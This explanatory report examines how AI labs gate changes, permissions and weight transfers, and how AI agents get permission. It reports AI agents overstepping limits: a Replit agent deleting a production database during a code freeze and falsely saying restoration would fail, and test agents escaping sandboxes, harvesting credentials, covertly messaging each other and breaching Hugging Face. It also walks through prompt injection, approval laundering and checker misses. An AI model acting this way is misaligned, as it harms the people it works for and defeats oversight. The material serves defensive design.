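Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated code that the bot depended on, which unexpectedly restored a set of old instructions. These included a line describing Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Grok was also instructed to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to echo extremist posts.

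xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. Part of that time was overnight, when a round-the-clock team should have been most useful. xAI didn't explain what the team did.

The July incident is weaker evidence about the promise of mandatory review, because xAI blamed a faulty update rather than an employee who avoided review. It does show that reviewing only the prompt file leaves a gap. If other code can add instructions to the prompt, the approval should cover the complete text that reaches the model. A server can assemble the fixed parts of the prompt, calculate their hash and block the bot from starting unless someone has approved that combination. The date and the user's post change every time, so they would go into marked slots outside the hash.

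xAI kept its promise to publish prompts only in part. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about political correctness was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts. Willison considered xAI's manual publishing process inadequate and recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI was still regularly releasing Grok's prompts. That was more than most developers did. Anthropic published the prompts for its Claude apps, while the institute found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

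In its safety framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) lists system prompts among its safeguards against misuse, because they instruct the model to refuse certain requests. It also assigns "risk owners" to audit whether staff follow the framework. But the framework has no rule about who may change a system prompt or who must review changes, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI made review mandatory.

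### A deleted database at Replit

Too much access to production can cause damage without anyone intending it. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people build software by describing what they want. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). This happened during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The agent also told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he was able to restore it.

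Lemkin's company, SaaStr, said the main cause was the agent's direct access to the production database during development. Lemkin hadn't realised that the preview and development versions of the app shared one database. Lemkin had also warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes, but the warnings were only text in a conversation and didn't change the agent's database permissions.

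Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable". He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent can't change the code. The product now includes the separation. According to Replit's documentation, agent sessions connect to the development database, while a published app normally uses a separate production one.

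This is a stronger fix than an approval prompt, because a mistaken command in a development session now deletes test data. Published code with the same mistake can still damage live records, so a company also needs to review what it publishes.

### The disputed outage at Amazon

In December 2025, an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* cites a Financial Times report that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had chosen to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on. According to The Decoder, the newspaper reported that the outage lasted 13 hours.

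Amazon rejected this account and blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it.

The two accounts agree about the access, though. In the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers involved hadn't needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

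The article also described a second incident involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false" and told the Financial Times that the incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. These statements can both be true if the second incident was internal.

Amazon then introduced mandatory peer review for production access. This should make it harder for one engineer to hold unexpectedly broad rights, but a reviewer who approves access for an afternoon may not know that someone will use it to delete an environment. For destructive actions, the reviewer should see the command and a list of what it will remove. A dry run, which simulates the command without changing anything, can produce that list.

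### Code review at OpenAI and Anthropic

According to OpenAI's 2024 account of its research infrastructure, more than one person must approve code before it is added to the deployment branch, the version that the company installs. OpenAI also restricts who can create, open or start the automated pipelines that build and test this infrastructure, because those pipelines have access to passwords and keys.

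OpenAI keeps the intended settings of its infrastructure in code, and its pipelines enforce them with every change, usually several times a day. This should limit how long an unapproved manual edit lasts. If the pipelines run every six hours and cover the edited setting, an edit made at a random time lasts three hours on average. This is useful for correcting mistakes, but three hours is plenty of time for an intruder to steal weights through a route the edit opened. The company should also send an alert when a pipeline finds a setting that differs from the code.

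These controls cover research computers. OpenAI's account doesn't describe how the company approves changes to ChatGPT's system prompt or safety filters, which may go through a different system.

Anthropic described its controls on code and infrastructure changes in May 2025. For code repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure, it requires signed commits and extra reviews on some changes. It also assigns critical parts of the code to designated teams, so an engineer can't get the required approval from a friend in another department. Anthropic reviews the security of infrastructure changes and checks signatures when it builds software, which helps ensure that the software it installs comes from reviewed code. It requires outside partners that host its models to use multi-party code review.

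The stated purpose is to prevent attacks through the software supply chain, such as someone slipping malicious code into a tool that Anthropic uses. Like OpenAI, Anthropic doesn't specify whether an edit to a production system prompt needs a second person's approval.

### When an AI model is one of the reviewers

Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. Claude also speeds up the re-review of minor updates to changes that people have already approved. When approvals are tied to exact text, correcting a spelling mistake would otherwise send the engineer back to a colleague.

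An AI reviewer reads every line, even on the fortieth change of the day. But two-party control depends on the second reviewer being able to catch what the first person missed or hid, which is less likely if both rely on the same model. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of harmful changes. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of harmful changes get past both. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot and the rest are independent, about 11% do.

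If Claude wrote the change and another copy of Claude reviews it, both are likely to miss the same problems. A human reviewer can also miss what the model missed if they read its summary first and then only skim the code.

An attacker can also prepare for an AI reviewer in ways that don't work on a human reviewer. Someone with access to the same model can privately test many versions of a malicious change and submit the one that passes. The change can even contain text meant to manipulate the reviewer. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard lists inputs designed to compromise AI code review among the threats from outside data.

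A sensible arrangement lets the AI reviewer block a change or send it to a person, but doesn't let it supply the second approval for anything sensitive. An attacker who fools the model still has to get past a human reviewer. The company should also define a "minor" change by what the file controls, because an attacker will make a harmful change small. Changing a filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 alters one character but could let through most of what the filter used to block.

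### Bringing outside data into a training set

Nobody can read a billion training records, so the draft by Thiergart and colleagues relies on a physically separate staging area and automated screening for outside data. Anything the software flags or can't process goes into quarantine, where a person clears or rejects it. The company may review everything in quarantine or only a sample large enough to check how well the screening works.

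The screening covers text, images, audio, video and code, with stricter thresholds for riskier material such as training data. Thiergart and colleagues also warn about coordinated attacks on software and training data. For example, an attacker could weaken the screening program, then submit data that the original version would have caught. Changes to that program should need the same approval as changes to the dataset.

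If the software misses a harmful record, probably nobody will look at it. A company could inspect a random sample of the data that passed, but this works only for common problems. If 250 harmful documents are hidden among 10 million, a reviewer who reads 1,000 random documents has a 2.5% chance of seeing one.

### Approving a version of a dataset

Once data is inside, the company can tie approvals to it with a versioned dataset, which keeps each version unchanged. The storage system hashes every file and lists the hashes in a manifest. A hash of the manifest identifies the whole dataset. Changing one record changes its file's hash, and therefore the manifest's.

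When someone freezes a version for training, the second reviewer approves the manifest's hash. The training job checks each file against the approved manifest as it reads and rejects any file altered since approval. This protects the approved version well, but it doesn't help the reviewer judge whether the data was good. What the reviewer should look at depends on how the data changed.

*Own analysis.*

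| Change | What the reviewer examines | What the approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| A new batch from outside | Source, screening results and a random sample | The batch's hash |
| Cleaning by a program | The program, and examples of what it removed or rewrote | The program and the version it starts from |
| Corrections by hand | Every changed record, or a sample if there are thousands | The list of corrections |
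| Freezing a version for training | Totals added, removed and changed since the last approved version | The manifest's hash |

Cleaning data with a program is the easiest large change to review, because a colleague can read a 50-line program even if it rewrites 100 million records. A separate machine can then run the approved program on the approved starting version and compare the result's hash with that of the engineer's dataset. If the hashes match, the engineer's dataset contains no extra edits. For this check to work, the program must produce the same output every time, so any random choices must use a recorded seed.

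Staff can restore an old dataset in minutes, but that doesn't repair a model that has already learned from the altered one. They also need a record of which version each run read and when. Suppose a 60-day run switched to a doctored version on day 25 and staff discover this on day 40. The record lets them return to the checkpoint from day 25 and lose 15 days of training, when they might otherwise have to start again.

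### The ByteDance intern

A person can also sabotage training without changing the dataset. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said its commercial models were unaffected and rejected reports of more than $10 million in damage as exaggerated. The following month, news outlets reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging unauthorised changes to code.

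These are an employer's accusations, and ByteDance didn't explain in its October statement how the interference worked. If the allegation about code is true, a perfect manifest for the training data wouldn't have prevented it. An approval for a large training run should therefore cover the code and settings as well as the dataset, and the machines should not start the run if any of the three differs from the approved version.

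Reviewing every change would be too slow for small experiments, because researchers may change their code dozens of times a day. The company can instead give each person a separate workspace and keep shared code read-only unless a change has been reviewed. An intern can then break their own experiment, but can't alter the files that a colleague's run will load.

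## When an AI agent makes the request

Suppose the engineer logs in with the security key at 10:00 and tells an AI agent to move checkpoint 41 from the test cluster to an evaluation cluster once the day's tests finish. The tests finish at 18:40, when the engineer is on a train, and the agent sends the storage service a request with a valid access token.

An agent can't touch a security key. The company could give it a software key, but the assertion would prove only that the agent's program was running. The login that produced the token is also almost nine hours old. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) points out that an agent can pause overnight and act the next morning on the previous day's login.

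Something the agent read may also have changed its plan. In a prompt injection, a web page, file or message contains instructions that the agent follows as if they came from its user. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents and found that all of them mix trusted instructions and untrusted text in the same model input. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains a payment request, which the agent passes to a second agent that handles finance, and the second agent makes the payment. The payment service receives a genuine credential and can't detect that the request came from the email.

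An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. In one example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In another, an agent looked for credentials beyond those it had for its task, though the post gives no rate for this.

The token at 18:40 therefore shows that someone once granted a permission, but not that anyone wants this checkpoint moved now or that the agent's reason is sound.

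### Three ways to give an agent permission

*Own analysis.*

| | The agent borrows the user's token | The agent has its own identity and gets permission per task | The agent pauses while a person approves on a separate device |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Whatever the token lets the user do | What the task needs | Nothing sensitive until someone agrees |
| Name in the log | The user's | The agent's and the user's | Both, plus the approver's |
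| Reach of an injected instruction | All of the user's access | The task's access | Whatever the person approves |
| Main cost | Excess permission | Defining each task's permission | Waiting, and too many prompts |

Letting an agent borrow the user's token takes the least work but gives the agent the most access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent with a common type of GitHub token. The agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository requires only two read-only tools.

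When an agent borrows an engineer's token, investigators also can't tell from the logs which of the two acted. In a 2026 industry survey, only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. Surapani and colleagues, who cite the survey, treat such surveys as indicative only.

If the agent has its own identity, it can present a token that names both agent-7 and the engineer it works for. It still needs a trustworthy starting identity, as a training job does. The task's permission should list the allowed operations, files, recipients and times, and whether the agent may pass work to other agents. But people don't give instructions in that form. If a model turns "move the checkpoint when the tests finish" into a list of permissions, an injected instruction might cause it to add permissions the task doesn't need. A template avoids this by having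 the engineer pick "move one checkpoint between company clusters" from a menu, then select the file and the two clusters. However, unusual tasks don't fit a template.

Permissions should also narrow whenever an agent hands part of a task to another agent. According to Surapani and colleagues, a helper agent in Amazon's Bedrock Agents runs with the permissions of its assigned role, not with a narrower set of the permissions the user delegated.

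Pausing to ask a person gives the best evidence that they want the action, but only if pauses are rare enough that people read the requests. Surapani and colleagues suggest combining the designs according to risk. For checkpoint 41, the agent can watch the tests all day under its own identity and pause only for the transfer.

### More permission or a fresher login

MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools, has a procedure named "step-up authorization". Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the specification dated 28 July, describes what happens when an agent's token lacks a permission. The server should refuse like this:

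```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="checkpoint:transfer",
  error_description="Transfer permission required"
```

The agent's software adds the missing permission to those it has already requested, asks the login server for a token that covers them all, and retries a few times at most. This resembles the step-up check in Bertocci and Campbell's standard but solves a different problem.

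| | More permission (MCP) | Fresher login (Bertocci and Campbell) |
|---|---|---|
| Web code | 403 | 401 |
| Error | `insufficient_scope` | `insufficient_user_authentication` |
| What the software requests | Wider permission | A more recent or stronger login |
| What success proves | The token covers the operation | A person has just logged in |

WorkOS notes that the MCP specification includes neither the fresh-login standard nor its fields. If the agent's token already allows transfers, the storage service has no standard way within MCP to require a login from the last five minutes. Software that mistakes a refusal over an old login for one over missing permissions could make things worse by requesting more permissions. WorkOS sells a product that fills this gap, but the specification's own list of standards confirms that the gap exists.

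MCP's procedure doesn't guarantee that a person takes part, either. The login server involves the user "if necessary", and an agent acting on its own behalf may also request more permissions. Surapani and colleagues consider the procedure a partial form of just-in-time access, because an agent can start with few permissions and request more when an operation requires them. But the specification calls for software to keep its earlier permissions when it requests new ones. The Agentic AI Foundation presents this as support for long tasks that need more permissions over time. It reduces the number of prompts, but by the end of the day the agent may hold every permission it has needed that day. The transfer permission should therefore be in a separate token that expires after one use.

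Agent software may lag behind the specification. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (February 2026), a user of the coding tool Cursor reported having to log out completely to grant one extra permission. This is only one report, but anyone with the same problem would be tempted to grant every permission at the start.

An MCP server can pause a request and send the user to a web page that the agent's software can't inspect. The server must check who opens the page, since an attacker could otherwise send the link to someone else. WorkOS recommends requiring a fresh login on that page.

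### Moving checkpoint 41

At 18:40 the agent proposes the transfer, and the storage service puts it on hold. The engineer's phone then shows:

```
MOVE A CHECKPOINT
File:         checkpoint 41, 1 TB, fingerprint 7d1e...09c4
From:         test cluster
To:           evaluation cluster
Afterwards:   delete the original
Requested by: agent-7, working for engineer-17
Your task:    "Move checkpoint 41 to the evaluation
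              cluster when the tests finish"
Agent read:   test logs; 2 outside web pages
Permission:   one transfer, within 30 minutes

[Approve once]   [Copy but don't delete]   [Refuse]
```

This follows the advice of Surapani and colleagues, who consider the prompt "Allow this action?" useless because people can't see what power they are granting the agent. They want a prompt to show the operation, its details, the material that influenced the agent and narrower alternatives. Parkinson and colleagues add that the explanation should come from facts the permission system holds, because an injected instruction may control any explanation the agent writes. The storage service therefore fills in every line, and the agent can't add a persuasive note.

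If the agent had switched clusters after reading on a web page that the evaluation cluster was faulty and that it should use another, the "To" line would no longer match the task, and the engineer could notice the difference in seconds. A bad destination in the original task would be harder to spot, because the two lines would match.

The engineer approves at 18:50 with a fresh login on the phone. Moving weights also requires two-party control. Since the agent works for the engineer, the engineer's approval counts only as the request. A colleague has to approve the same details, and does so at 18:52.

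As with a prompt change, both approvals cover a hash, here of the whole operation:

approved operation = SHA-256(action + file fingerprint + source + destination + expiry + random number)

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action a user approves differs from the one that takes place. The hash prevents this if the storage service compares it with the operation immediately before the operation starts. The service then gives the one-use token to a transfer program instead of the agent, so the agent never holds a credential that can read the weights.

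| What changes after approval | What happens |
|---|---|
| The agent names a different file or cluster | The hash differs, so the service refuses and requires new approvals |
| Someone overwrites checkpoint 41 | The fingerprint differs, so the evaluation cluster discards the copy and the original stays |
| The cluster's name now leads to other machines | The transfer fails, if the approval identifies the cluster by its certificate and not only its name |
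| The connection drops halfway | The program may resume the same transfer until 19:22 |
| The agent requests the transfer again afterwards | The token is spent, so the service refuses |
| The engineer cancels the task | The service stops the transfer, even in the middle |

When the copy finishes, the evaluation cluster checks the fingerprint, the program deletes the original, and the permission lapses at about 19:06. If something delays the transfer, the permission still lapses at 19:22. If nobody answers the request, it expires after an hour and the agent leaves the checkpoint where it is. The evaluation then starts late, which is acceptable because the job could have waited until morning.

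The service also needs to handle refusals carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another way to do a task after a denial. This helps when the person objected only to the method. If the engineer objects to moving the checkpoint at all, the service should end the task's permission so that the agent can't try a different tool.

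### Many permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one

Because the hash covers only one transfer, it can't detect a series of small actions that are each allowed. Suppose an agent is allowed to read training examples and to attach files of up to 10 megabytes to support tickets that an outside vendor can open. A 5-gigabyte set of specialist-written examples would fit in 500 attachments. At one a minute, the agent would finish in a little over eight hours, and every attachment would pass its check.

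This is the largest gap that Surapani and colleagues found in their September 2026 review, which draws on 89 sources chosen from about 180. They propose seven requirements for controlling agents' permissions and rate how well ten families of mechanisms meet each one.

| Requirement | Best rating for any family |
|---|---|
| Trace every action to a responsible person | Substantial |
| State explicitly what that person delegated | Substantial |
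| Narrow the permission at each handover | Complete |
| Limit the combined effect of permitted actions | Partial |
| End permission when the task ends or someone revokes it | Substantial |
| Enforce the rules outside the model | Complete |
| Keep records that nobody can quietly alter | Substantial |

A mechanism is "complete" only within its own scope. A sandbox, for instance, can fully control which files a program opens on one machine, but it can't check whether the user wanted an email sent.

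Eight of the ten families got no credit for combined effects. The other two got partial credit. One tracks which data may flow to which outputs, and the other records how each action came about. Neither limits an agent's total use of information according to its task. Surapani and colleagues also assessed three example systems, including an MCP server and Bedrock Agents, and none had such a limit.

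The ratings are judgements, and two authors who scored the 70 combinations separately initially disagreed on nine. Many of the sources are preprints, and a rating of "none" means only that the reviewed literature contained nothing suitable. Still, the finding is plausible, because most access systems decide on one request at a time.

A running total, like the cap on sampling training data, partly solves this problem. If the agent's task allows 50 megabytes of attachments, the sixth full-sized one fails. But a total doesn't limit what an agent can infer. An agent that reads calendars, tickets and code changes might work out the date of an unannounced launch that none of them mentions, and put it in a one-line message.

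### A budget for permission

Parkinson and colleagues proposed a broader kind of running total in October 2026. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and borrows more for a limited time. Each borrowed permission uses up units of a budget for every minute the agent holds it, and the agent can see the rates. When the budget runs out, the agent loses all the permissions it borrowed.

cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

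Each w is the power of one borrowed permission: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Each h starts at 1 and is higher for permissions requested after a burst of other requests. The multiplier s depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination, which in the paper's example is untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out. It is 1.5 when the session has one of the three and 3 when it has two, and the system always refuses the third. Returning a permission doesn't lower s, because the agent may retain what it read.

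The paper illustrates the idea with a short simulation and contains no experiments with real agents. Parkinson and colleagues chose the simulation's settings themselves and warn against treating it as an empirical result. The simulated coding agent has a budget of 600 units that refills by 5 units a minute, and its owner has 48 private code repositories.

In one task, the agent repairs a failing build. It reads the code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then reads and writes for six minutes at 14 units a minute, and returns both permissions after using 93 units in total. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units.

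In another task, the agent receives an injected instruction to collect private code and publish it. It requests access to one private repository a minute and gets eight before the remaining budget is too small for a ninth. It keeps access to each for 11 to 18 minutes, until the budget runs out. The system refuses both attempts to publish because the session already combines untrusted text with private data. The owner receives one alarming request for 22 more repositories instead of 22 separate prompts.

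The fixed ban on the combination stopped the theft, while the budget only limited how much the agent could read. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a disclosure can take seconds, and they recommend either a ban or approval of each use when the harm can't be undone, which is the case for model weights. Their guarantees also hold only if every route passes through the permission system and someone correctly labels the sensitive data.

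It is also unknown whether agents would respond to the prices. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 models chose a needlessly powerful tool more than 30% of the time. They propose comparing four groups of agents: those that see no prices, those with a written instruction to use little permission, those that see prices, and those that see prices and have an enforced budget. Until someone runs that comparison, only the enforced parts of the design are worth relying on.

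### How often people say yes

People accept nearly all of an agent's requests. Anthropic's earlier post reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the rate at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore ran a study with 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

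The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss, and it fits what happens when colleagues approve each other's requests too often.

Prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effects. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, runs whatever that script contains.

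*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be supervising in a different way. Interrupting requires someone to be watching the coding session, so it wouldn't help the engineer on the train.

### Letting a model approve

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a second model that checks the agent's actions. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to justify a bad action. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to decide.

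In Anthropic's study, the checker blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%, and its performance didn't decline in long sessions. Human testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar option. When the agent requests permission to leave its sandbox, a separate reviewer agent decides, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". OpenAI reports that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. In OpenAI's internal use, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox. This rate measures convenience rather than safety, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%.

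The argument against automated approval is that it makes subtler mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, Anthropic's checker missed about nine (17%). In those cases, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded the user had consented. For instance, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

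*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found much higher miss rates for actions outside what the user had authorised. Claude Code's checker missed 67% of 24 actions, Codex's missed 92% of 84, and the one in Alibaba's Qwen Code missed 80% of 35. These samples are small, and another comparison in the paper gives Claude Code's misses as 10 of 24, or 42%. The results are compatible with the 89%, because Anthropic's study used obviously dangerous commands, whereas an unauthorised action can look ordinary. For example, moving a checkpoint to the wrong cluster uses the same command as moving it to the right one.

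A stronger model from the same company didn't reduce the misses for Codex or Qwen Code. Explicitly stating what the user had authorised helped far more, cutting miss rates to 8% for Claude Code, 20–26% for Codex and 20% for Qwen Code. All three also blocked fewer legitimate actions.

A company could get such a statement from the agent's plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests they read plans more carefully. The engineer could approve a plan in the morning, and an automated checker could compare each command with it during the day. Even a miss rate of 8% is too high for weight transfers, so requests for those should still go to the engineer's phone and to a colleague. Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

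## Access that the checks do not cover

The storage service put the transfer of checkpoint 41 on hold until it had a fresh login and a colleague's approval. A lot of access is never put on hold like this. A program may already have a working credential, or an account may be exempt. An employee may also pass every check and then misuse the access, and the weights may be on a machine in another company's building.

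### Shared credentials and the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The AI agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet. They escaped and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, largely because they were looking for answers to the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible.

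The agents collected many kinds of credentials. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 secrets stored at OpenAI.

| Where | Credentials the agents reached |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's software package service | A service credential that many research jobs shared, administrator credentials, and the key that signs them |
| OpenAI's cloud | Stored secrets, including credentials for security monitoring, and tokens for identity management and software builds |
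| Hugging Face | User tokens that were already public, and service credentials for cloud accounts, databases, code repositories and staff messaging |

A program can present one of these credentials without anyone touching a security key, so a step-up check could not have stopped the agents. Two-party control could not have stopped them either, because they never had to file a request.

The credential was shared by design. OpenAI explains in its technical report that many research jobs used it to fetch software packages, and that agents used it to leave each other messages without exploiting any flaw. When jobs share a credential, the log doesn't show which job used it, and staff can't cut off one job without cutting off the rest.

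Shorter token lifetimes would have helped only a little. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator access on several clusters in under 13 hours. One-hour tokens would have expired a dozen times in that period, but an agent that controls a machine can collect each new token as it arrives.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research jobs on 5 and 6 July, after heavy agent activity had knocked the package service offline. The company resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw. Removing the credential was sensible, but a flaw in a service can let a program do things it has no permission to do.

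The restart should have had a separate check. An internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to one of the tests but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The leaders handling the July outage didn't know how significant the messages were. A company could require a second person to approve restarting a halted workload, as with a weight export, and only after reading every open alert about that workload. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

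### What OpenAI changed in August

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced stronger protection and encryption of weights for its more capable models. OpenAI also paused any work on its then-unreleased Astra model that didn't meet the new requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) added that OpenAI had reconfigured its research environment to remove potentially vulnerable shared services and "reduce standing privileges". OpenAI didn't publish how many accounts had standing privileges before or after the change, so outsiders can't judge the size of the reduction.

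Most of the other changes confine programs instead of checking their identity. High-risk code has to run in a virtual machine behind two separate layers of network restrictions, and OpenAI has added controls to stop a job from changing its own network boundary. If a monitor finds a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That limit is much shorter than 13 hours, but a one-terabyte checkpoint can be copied out in 13 minutes, so weights still need an egress limit.

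These measures take substantial computing and time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers, and the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

For service accounts, the best substitute for a prompt is a separate identity for each job, with a named owner and permission to do only what that job needs. A person can then approve the job's code and permissions once, before it starts. The company also needs a complete inventory. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all jobs using the model family behind the incident were shut down, and had locked the weights. They then found another checkpoint from that family, which they shut down on 29 July.

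The remedy for stolen credentials is to replace them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. Replacing credentials ends an intruder's access only if staff find every stolen credential and every account the intruder created. At OpenAI, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had made.

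### Exceptions that never end

Anthropic's May 2025 list of unfinished security work begins with exceptions and bypasses, followed by better measurement of how promptly the company resolves exceptions. The list gives no numbers for either item.

A ban on exceptions would probably make security worse, and OpenAI considers some of them vital in research. If new hardware arrives with software that can't renew a short-lived token, researchers will either get an exception, which the company can at least monitor, or hide a permanent key somewhere.

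Counting exceptions by number alone understates them. In the earlier example, 25 two-hour grants a week added up to 50 account-hours of access to weights. One account that is exempt from expiry adds 168, more than three times as much as all the grants together. An exception should therefore have a record that shows its scope as well as its existence:

```
{
  "control": "expiring access to weights",
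  "exempt": "service account backup-3",
  "reason": "old backup software cannot renew tokens",
  "compensation": "read only, from two named machines",
  "owner": "engineer-32",
  "opened": "2026-12-02",
  "expires": "2027-01-01",
  "renewals": 0
}
```

The expiry date largely determines how many exceptions pile up:

number open = number granted per week × weeks each one lasts

If a company grants four exceptions a week and each lasts 90 days, about 51 are open at any time. With a 30-day limit, about 17 are. Renewals can push the number back up, so each renewal should need a more senior approver than the last. Cutting off a backup job without notice could leave the company with no spare copy of a model, so the owner should get a warning a week before the exception expires. The job should lose access at expiry unless someone renews the exception.

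A register contains only the exceptions that people file. To estimate the rest, a company can run two independent searches, such as one through cloud permissions and one through network logs. Suppose the first finds 30 accounts that bypass the rule, the second finds 20, and 15 appear in both. The second search found half of the accounts that the first one found, so it probably found about half of all such accounts, which suggests a total of 40. Together the searches found 35, so about five remain. This estimate is rough because an account that is hard to find in one search may also be hard to find in the other.

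Anthropic has had a similar large gap in a safeguard other than an access check. According to The Next Web, 133 million contractor chats ran with the filters against biological weapons switched off, and Anthropic had to correct its previous risk report in the August 2026 one. The case illustrates how long a safeguard can be missing when a company believes it is in place.

Inside the company, the security team should report the number of open exceptions, their account-hours, the age of the oldest, and the number of unrecorded exceptions found in searches. A rise in unrecorded exceptions is bad news, but a rise in recorded ones may mean that staff have stopped hiding them.

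### Employees who are allowed in

An authorised employee can take confidential files without a stolen credential or an exception to the checks. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI infrastructure to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to a 2024 US indictment. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

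Ding took the 500 files at a rate of about ten a week, or two per working day. He had legitimate access to confidential material, so making him log in again would only have confirmed his identity. An alarm set at 50 files a day would never have gone off. The egress limits that protect weights wouldn't have helped either. At 1.5 megabits per second, stealing a large model would take a month, but all 500 files could leave in about 45 minutes if each was one megabyte.

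A running total of files opened over several months would catch more, but engineers open thousands of files for ordinary reasons. Where the files go is a better signal than how many someone reads. A company can block uploads from work computers to personal accounts and investigate any that get through, even if there are only two a day.

Know-how is harder still to guard, because an employee can take it without copying a file. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways in which attackers could obtain the techniques behind better AI systems. These techniques are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal one. Someone granted access to a design document for an hour still remembers the design after the access expires.

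Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main remedy, dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. Its first stages build on ordinary need-to-know rules. Protection against the most capable states could require isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some measures might need government help and years of preparation.

Compartmentalisation also makes two-party control harder. A colleague must know something about the work to judge a request, so the more narrowly a company divides knowledge, the fewer colleagues qualify. A project known to six people may have only one or two suitable approvers, who are also likely to be the requester's closest coworkers.

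### Does Anthropic's policy cover insiders now?

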